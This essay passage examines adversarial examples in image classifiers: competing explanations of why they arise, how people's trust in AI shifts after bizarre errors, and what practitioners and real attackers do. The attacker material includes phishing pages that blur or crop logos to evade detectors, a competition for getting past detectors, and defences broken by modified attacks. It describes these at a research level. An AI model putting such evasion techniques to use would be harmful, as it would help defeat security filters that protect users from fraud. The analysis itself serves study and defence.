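Buckner suggests three ways to find out. Researchers could trace each kind of pattern to the design choice that produces it, as they have done with the checkerboard marks that some image generators leave. They could check whether very different methods find the same pattern. They could test whether acting on the pattern changes the thing it is supposed to describe; treating his migraine, for example, would have changed nothing in the forest. The experiment by Li and colleagues resembles the second test and favours the artefact view, because other training methods made little use of the patterns.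 Against that view, Ilyas and colleagues found that networks of five different designs could learn from the same relabelled photographs. But all five learned by predicting labels, so this is weaker evidence that the patterns are independent of the method.

Buckner's proposal also has limits, some of which he points out himself. Whether something is an artefact can depend on its purpose. For example, the film director J. J. Abrams deliberately put lens flares in his *Star Trek* films. A pattern that people can't see is also not necessarily an artefact. Many birds have an additional type of colour receptor and can see real differences in plumage that are invisible to most people. Buckner suggests a way to classify the patterns but no experiment for doing so, so his proposal does not yet explain any particular adversarial image.

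### Why researchers have not settled on one cause

The oldest account still in use is that many small changes, all pushing in the same direction, add up to a large one. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* cited it in 2026. Ilyas and colleagues objected that some adversarial examples succeed where the network does not behave linearly, and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. The account is also better at explaining why a small change can have a large effect than why separately trained networks are sensitive to the same changes.

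Other researchers look for the cause in the enormous number of possible images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images to which a network gives a particular label with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network's confidence passed 90%. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they estimated that the samples varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible independent directions. Real photographs of one kind of object varied in only about 10 to 20, depending on the estimation method. They argue that such a large set comes so close to almost every picture that a small change is enough to reach it. In a comparison of 18 networks, those whose sets had fewer dimensions were more robust, which fits their argument.

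Starting from random noise may have inflated the figure of 3,060, because noise already varies in every direction. The theory also predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. Salvatore and colleagues calculated that the typical distance from a random image to a simplified, ellipsoid-shaped set falls from about 103 levels (root mean square) to about 33 as the set's dimensions increase from a few to 3,072. Attacks on ordinary networks need far smaller changes than 33 levels.

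*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes tests on collections of photographs at several resolutions. For one collection, the average root-mean-square change in a successful attack fell from about 6.6 levels at the lowest resolution to about 1.7 at the highest, assuming that pixel values ran from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that more pixels make a network easier to mislead. But the paper doesn't establish whether the cause is the geometry of large images, the structure of real photographs or the networks themselves.

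Another explanation is based on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. A layer of 20 units can represent 100 features if only a few of them occur at a time, because the features can share units. As a result, activating one feature also slightly activates others. This spillover is normally too weak to matter, but an attacker can activate many features a little so that their spillover adds up in the feature that determines the network's answer.

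Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small artificial networks. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to mislead, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network, a strong attack raised the average number of active features in the final stage from 126 to 351, as expected if the attack exploits spillover. But Gorton and Lewis could not vary superposition in a real network and had to estimate it indirectly, so they concluded that superposition is at least one cause and left open whether it is the main one. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, present the same mechanism as a complement to explanations based on the data or the network's design.

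Several of these accounts could be right at once, because they partly answer different questions. One may explain how a small change grows as it passes through a network, and another why two networks share a weakness. The balance between causes can also shift with the size of the perturbation. Crawford and colleagues measured this by training four more copies of an attacked network from different random starting points. If an adversarial image barely changed the copies' average answer, they counted it as a "bug" of the attacked network. If it changed the answer about as much as a real photograph of the target class would, they counted it as exploiting non-robust features that the copies shared.

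By the loosest of their three cut-offs, bugs made up 64.3% of successful attacks at a limit of 1 level, 39.6% at 3 levels, 14.5% at 5 levels and 0.2% at 8 levels. By the strictest cut-off, the share at 1 level was 23.1%. These figures assume that all the copies learned much the same features, and they come from one type of network and a collection of small photographs. Crawford and colleagues supported the distinction with a separate test, in which they applied small random rotations, crops and colour changes to adversarial images with a limit of 16 levels. Images from a standard attack were still mislabelled 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of the images designed not to transfer went back to the correct label.

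One common explanation of an adversarial photograph is that the machine picked up a real pattern that people overlook. By the loosest cut-off, this would be wrong for most of the successful attacks at 1 level and right for almost all of those at 8 levels. Someone given this explanation could not tell from the picture alone whether it was right.

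## What people conclude about machines from strange errors

Someone who calls a clear photograph of a panda a gibbon probably knows little about animals, because people who can recognise difficult things can nearly always recognise easy ones. The same mistake is poor evidence that a classifier is bad at recognising animals. GoogLeNet labelled the original panda correctly, and it mislabelled the altered copy only because Goodfellow and colleagues had calculated which way to move each pixel value.

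In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) divide everyday reasoning about AI into two assumptions. The first is that success depends on ability and task difficulty, so failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. The second, which they call human projection, is that tasks that are difficult for people are also difficult for AI.

An invented example shows where the reasoning fails. Suppose good observers name the animal in a clear photograph 98% of the time and poor observers 70% of the time. For a blurred photograph, the rates are 60% and 20%. If an observer is equally likely to be good or poor, a mistake on the blurred photograph lowers the chance that the observer is good from 50% to 33%, while a mistake on the clear one lowers it to 6%.

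Now suppose the observer is a classifier and the clear photograph is an adversarial example that good and poor classifiers both get wrong 99% of the time. The mistake is equally likely either way, so the chance that the classifier is good at ordinary photographs should stay at 50%. Anyone who lowers it to 6% is judging the picture by how hard it would be for a person. The mistake is some evidence that the classifier isn't robust, because a robust model would have been less likely to make it.

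### Judging by what people find hard

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people barely predicts their difficulty for a machine. They used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems and the average person 67%, but its success on a problem had no reliable relation to how hard the problem was for people.

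They then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 to predict a randomly chosen person's. For each additional percentage point of people who had failed a problem, participants lowered their predicted chance of success by 0.65 points for a person and 0.32 points for ChatGPT. Participants allowed somewhat for the difference between people and machines, but not nearly enough. When they learned how ChatGPT had done on another problem, they lost more confidence in it after a failure if people found that problem easy, and gained more after a success if people found it hard.

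These predictions are not unreasonable, because someone new to ChatGPT has few better guides than how hard people find a problem. In another experiment, 117 participants each made 60 decisions about whether a person or an AI system should solve a problem, and could learn from seeing whether each choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the problems marked blue and 23% of those marked green, while the AI system solved 66% of both. Participants then assigned ten more problems of each colour. Giving the blue ones to people and the green ones to the AI system would produce 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI system.

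When the AI system had a name and a human-like manner, 34% of participants gave it every problem and 55% found the best division. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented it as a neutral "black box", the figures were 15% and 73%. The groups had only 59 and 58 members, and the second difference was barely significant (p = 0.046). Giving the system every problem also lowered scores by little more than one problem in twenty, which made the mistake hard to notice. Still, the experiment shows that projection can make people trust a machine too much as well as too little.

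The field experiment comes closer to adversarial images, because it varied how strange an error looked while keeping the usefulness of the answer the same. It used Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and children but sometimes answers the wrong question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of real conversations like these, whose answers other parents had rated equally useless, but one more reasonable than the other. They showed 451 current or expectant parents the reasonable errors and 454 the unreasonable ones.

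Belief in Dewey's performance fell 80% more after the unreasonable errors, and trust fell 75% more. When people were offered a link either to the chatbot or to articles on parenting, 39% of those who had seen unreasonable errors chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Only about 6 people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second later used Dewey, so the effect on actual use is much less certain.

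Dreyfuss and Raux consider the stronger reaction to bizarre errors a mistake, since most of Dewey's answers are highly useful. Their experiment shows more clearly that people react this way than that they are wrong to. Bizarre errors might well be more common in bad chatbots, and participants had no way to check. The reaction is more clearly a mistake when the error comes from a targeted adversarial image, because the designer decides how bizarre the error will be. Szegedy and colleagues chose "ostrich" as the target class for every photograph, so the absurdity of that answer doesn't measure how poorly AlexNet recognised things.

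### From one answer to the next

A single error does not change people's minds about everything a machine does. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, from law to arithmetic, in two standard tests of language models. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate.

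Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs of questions would change people's minds, and used its predictions to choose most of the later pairs. They collected 18,972 judgements in total. On 492 new pairs, BERT ranked a pair that changed beliefs above one that did not about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple rule based only on whether the model being judged had answered correctly. How people generalise is thus fairly predictable from the content of the questions. For example, a wrong answer about chemistry tends to affect expectations about metabolism, but a right answer about a television comedy does not change what people expect on arithmetic.

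Errors seem to influence people's expectations more than successes do. BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. These figures are predictions for 10,000 random pairs, not direct counts, but the survey answers showed the same pattern. In one example, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour would change what people expected on a difficult chemistry question, while a correct answer would hardly affect it. Dreyfuss and Raux's account implies this pattern, since failing an easy task is more revealing than passing it.

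A model's successes can also mislead people about what else it can do. Vafa and colleagues describe an imaginary model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Someone who has seen it solve the hardest problems may reasonably use it for all three kinds, and if there are equal numbers of each, a third of the answers will be wrong. A weaker model that can do only arithmetic might cause fewer errors, because people would use it only for arithmetic. A real model, Llama-2 70B, misled people in a similar way. It correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a football match, which made people more confident that it could answer an almost identical question, but it answered that question incorrectly.

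To compare eight models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well each one's actual answers matched what people would expect of it. For one question the score is

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, b is the person's belief that it will be correct, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A larger α represents a more cautious user, who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). For users who require 50% confidence, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. For users who require 99%, it had the lowest, 0.379, although the highest was only 0.392. The scores use BERT's estimates in place of real people's beliefs and 500 sampled pairs, so the reversal is suggestive at best.

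*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) seems to contradict this. It reports that people expect an AI system's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence against it. The two findings are compatible if people connect only abilities that seem related. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest this when they note that people may see mathematics as closer to physics than to literature. On that view, a mislabelled panda would make people less confident that a classifier can recognise other animals, but would not affect their confidence in a translation program.

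### From one system to another

People also blame systems that had no part in a failure. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, mostly about public services, with 3,724 participants. In the basic design, participants read about a serious mistake, such as a sudden cut in a disabled woman's hours of home care. Half read that an algorithm had made the mistake, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make a similar mistake elsewhere.

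| Failure described | Participants | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability care hours | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security payments | 300, matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Accusations of benefit fraud | 202 with a background in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 |

The gap is consistent, but only about half to two thirds of a point. Participants also expected people to make further mistakes. None of these four studies included a group that hadn't read about a failure, so part of the gap might reflect a lower opinion of algorithms from the start. Longoni and colleagues partly addressed this in the unemployment study by telling all participants that 35% to 40% of such calculations are inaccurate.

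Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to a belief that algorithms are all much alike. In the unemployment study, participants rated the similarity of algorithms at 5.60 out of 7 and that of people at 4.46, and this difference statistically accounted for most of the gap in expected failures. This is weak evidence of a cause, because participants rated similarity after they had predicted failure. A further study with 403 people is more convincing, because the gap disappeared when the researchers told participants that the systems had little in common. Participants' scores on a 16-question test of AI and algorithms made no detectable difference to how much they generalised.

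Longoni and colleagues argue that it is probably wrong to expect other benefit systems to fail because one did, since different contractors and agencies build them. The same expectation is partly right for adversarial images, because they often transfer from one model to another. Someone who sees one ordinary classifier fail will usually be right to expect that others are vulnerable too, but not that they will all fail on the same picture. Nakkiran's images, for example, almost never had the same effect on a second network.

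Losing confidence in a machine is also different from blaming it. Longoni and colleagues review experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm and a person err relied less on the algorithm, unless it could learn. But in other experiments, people were less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible, and more forgiving of companies whose algorithms had caused harm. People can therefore answer a question about "trust" differently depending on whether it concerns future performance, willingness to use the system or moral blame.

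### Errors in pictures

None of these experiments used adversarial images, and no published study appears to have shown such images to lay people and then measured their trust in the classifier. The experiments in which people detected perturbations or guessed a machine's label did not measure how reliable those people thought the machine was. Extending the findings on mathematics problems and benefit decisions to a mislabelled panda is therefore an inference.

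Research on other errors involving pictures gives this idea some support. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), which deals with systems that watch for people on the track, argues that observers probably do not just count how many people a system misses. They may forgive a miss in poor light or when something blocks the view, and judge a miss more harshly when they cannot make sense of it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues had 577 people work with an AI system that drew diagrams, and deliberately introduced errors into 10%, 30% or 50% of its output. People relied on the system less after seeing more errors. However, these errors were badly drawn diagrams rather than mislabelled photographs, and they did not result from an attack on the system.

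People may react strongly to adversarial images because naming a panda is very easy for them, and a wrong label with 99% confidence looks less excusable than a hesitant one. But people who know that somebody designed the picture to cause the error may blame the designer instead of the classifier. An experiment could test this by showing all participants the same photographs and wrong labels, but telling only half of them about the attack. Participants would then predict how often the classifier is right about ordinary and altered photographs, and how often a different classifier is right about each.

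### What practitioners expect

People who build such systems tend to worry about things other than attacks. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at small European companies and asked them to draw their systems and mark possible threats. Most had studied machine learning, and nine of the 14 who filled in a questionnaire had doctorates. Five of the 15 did not mention attacks on machine learning until the interviewers brought them up, and about five others said they were not very concerned. Seven doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability, and one who worked in medicine was unsure what anyone could gain by fooling the company's model.

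Many also confused these attacks with ordinary hacking, as newspapers have. When the interviewers described adversarial inputs, one participant replied that an attacker would have to know "which keys we use", meaning the keys that control access to a system.

After discussing the subject, six of the 15 participants said they felt insecure about it, including some who had just called it a low priority. Nine believed they already had a defence in place, often a routine, such as having a person check the output, that they had adopted for another reason. One participant who worked in cybersecurity had seen criminals exploit gaps in AI systems for fraud, probably without knowing that researchers had a name for it.

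Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and two multinational companies refused to take part. *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) summarises other surveys of practitioners, which found a similar lack of urgency. It also includes an economic reason from the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that many simpler attacks already get past detectors, so there is little point in prioritising this kind.

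### What attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples in records of real attacks. In August 2022, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, held more than 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion", the security term for getting past a classifier, returned two reports, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

Apruzzese and colleagues then examined a commercial program that uses several image classifiers to recognise phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the program analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The tricks were simple, and attackers have used similar ones against text-reading software for decades. Twenty-five pages altered the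 style of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo and 20 cropped it, and some pages used more than one trick. Nothing suggested that anyone had calculated a gradient, although the researchers admit that they cannot be certain.

The conclusion is weaker than it looks because of how the study selected pages. It drew on pages the program was uncertain about, but a successful adversarial image often produces a confident wrong answer, so a phishing page that the program confidently judged harmless would have been left out. The researchers also picked out suspicious pages by eye, which would miss a perturbation too small to see. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common and effective, but it doesn't show how many subtle attacks went unnoticed.

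It also does not show that attackers ignore image classifiers. A logo blurred to deceive a classifier is an adversarial example by the definition Elsayed and colleagues adopted, because someone designed it to cause a mistake. Attackers do seem to deceive classifiers, but rarely with the mathematical method.

A 2021 competition showed that people can fool phishing detectors without using gradients. Contestants had to modify ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. They didn't know how the detectors worked but, unlike most criminals, could see a phishing score for every attempt. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners, a team of two, used 320 queries and took 42 days, while a contestant working alone used 608 queries and took 12 days. Both teams relied mainly on their knowledge of web pages.

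Real services can be harder to study from outside. As Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, Facebook's spam defence checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and unusual activity before a classifier examines the content. A spammer whose picture does not appear does not know which check stopped it, and so learns little about how to design the next one.

### A curiosity or a master key

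The best case for dismissing adversarial images as a laboratory curiosity is that attackers have cheaper methods and usually lack access to the neural network's internals, while robust training is expensive and tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) concludes from a survey of the literature that many of these threats do not justify the expense and lost accuracy, and that changes elsewhere in a system's design can often reduce the risk. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for network intrusion detectors, which outsiders cannot normally query. But it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of real attacks, so it is not independent evidence of how rare they are.

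This case supports spending the money elsewhere for now, but it doesn't show that the attacks would fail. Zhao and colleagues misled commercial models without access to their internals, so secrecy is a limited defence. Incentives can also change. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) write in *Mind the Gap* that AI security threats are "increasingly exploited in practice", though they mean threats to AI in general, not only altered pictures. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, treats attacks on machine learning as a practical risk, classifying them and describing ways to manage their consequences.

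The opposite mistake is to regard the panda as proof that anyone can defeat any system at will. The best support for this view is the history of failed defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes defences that seemed to work because they made the gradient useless to an attacker, which stopped standard attacks but left the adversarial examples in place. Modified attacks got around seven of the nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. This result and the phishing competition make it reasonable to doubt any claim that a classifier is secure.

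Attackers cannot fool classifiers at will, because success depends on what they can change and what they know. With changes limited to 4 levels, Zhao and colleagues succeeded no more than 20% of the time against four of the five commercial models they compared. Robust models also resist many attacks that defeat ordinary networks. And misleading a classifier doesn't help a spammer if another check has already blocked the account.

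### When somebody chooses the images

A classifier's accuracy is normally the share of correct answers on test images that nobody chose in order to cause errors. In symbols, it is the probability that f(x) = y, where x is an image drawn from the test collection, y its correct label and f(x) the classifier's answer. Accuracy under attack is the probability that

f(x + δ) = y for every permitted perturbation δ.

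An attacker may leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under attack can never be higher than ordinary accuracy. A classifier that gets 20% of ordinary photographs wrong will get at least 20% wrong under attack. But high ordinary accuracy does not guarantee high accuracy under attack. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, ordinary networks labelled 95.3% of unaltered photographs correctly and 0% of attacked ones, with a root mean square change of only about 2.3 levels.

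If such a network sorts 10,000 photographs like those in its test collection, it should make about 470 mistakes, and adversarial examples do not raise that estimate. But if an attacker with full access to the network can alter all 10,000 photographs by that small amount, the network could get every one wrong.

The relevant measure of accuracy depends on where the images come from. A biologist sorting pictures from her own wildlife cameras can rely on ordinary accuracy if the test photographs resembled hers in lighting, distance and species. Many of the images a phishing filter receives come from people trying to evade it, so its users need to know how it performs against deliberate attacks, including blurred and cropped logos and perturbations too small to see.
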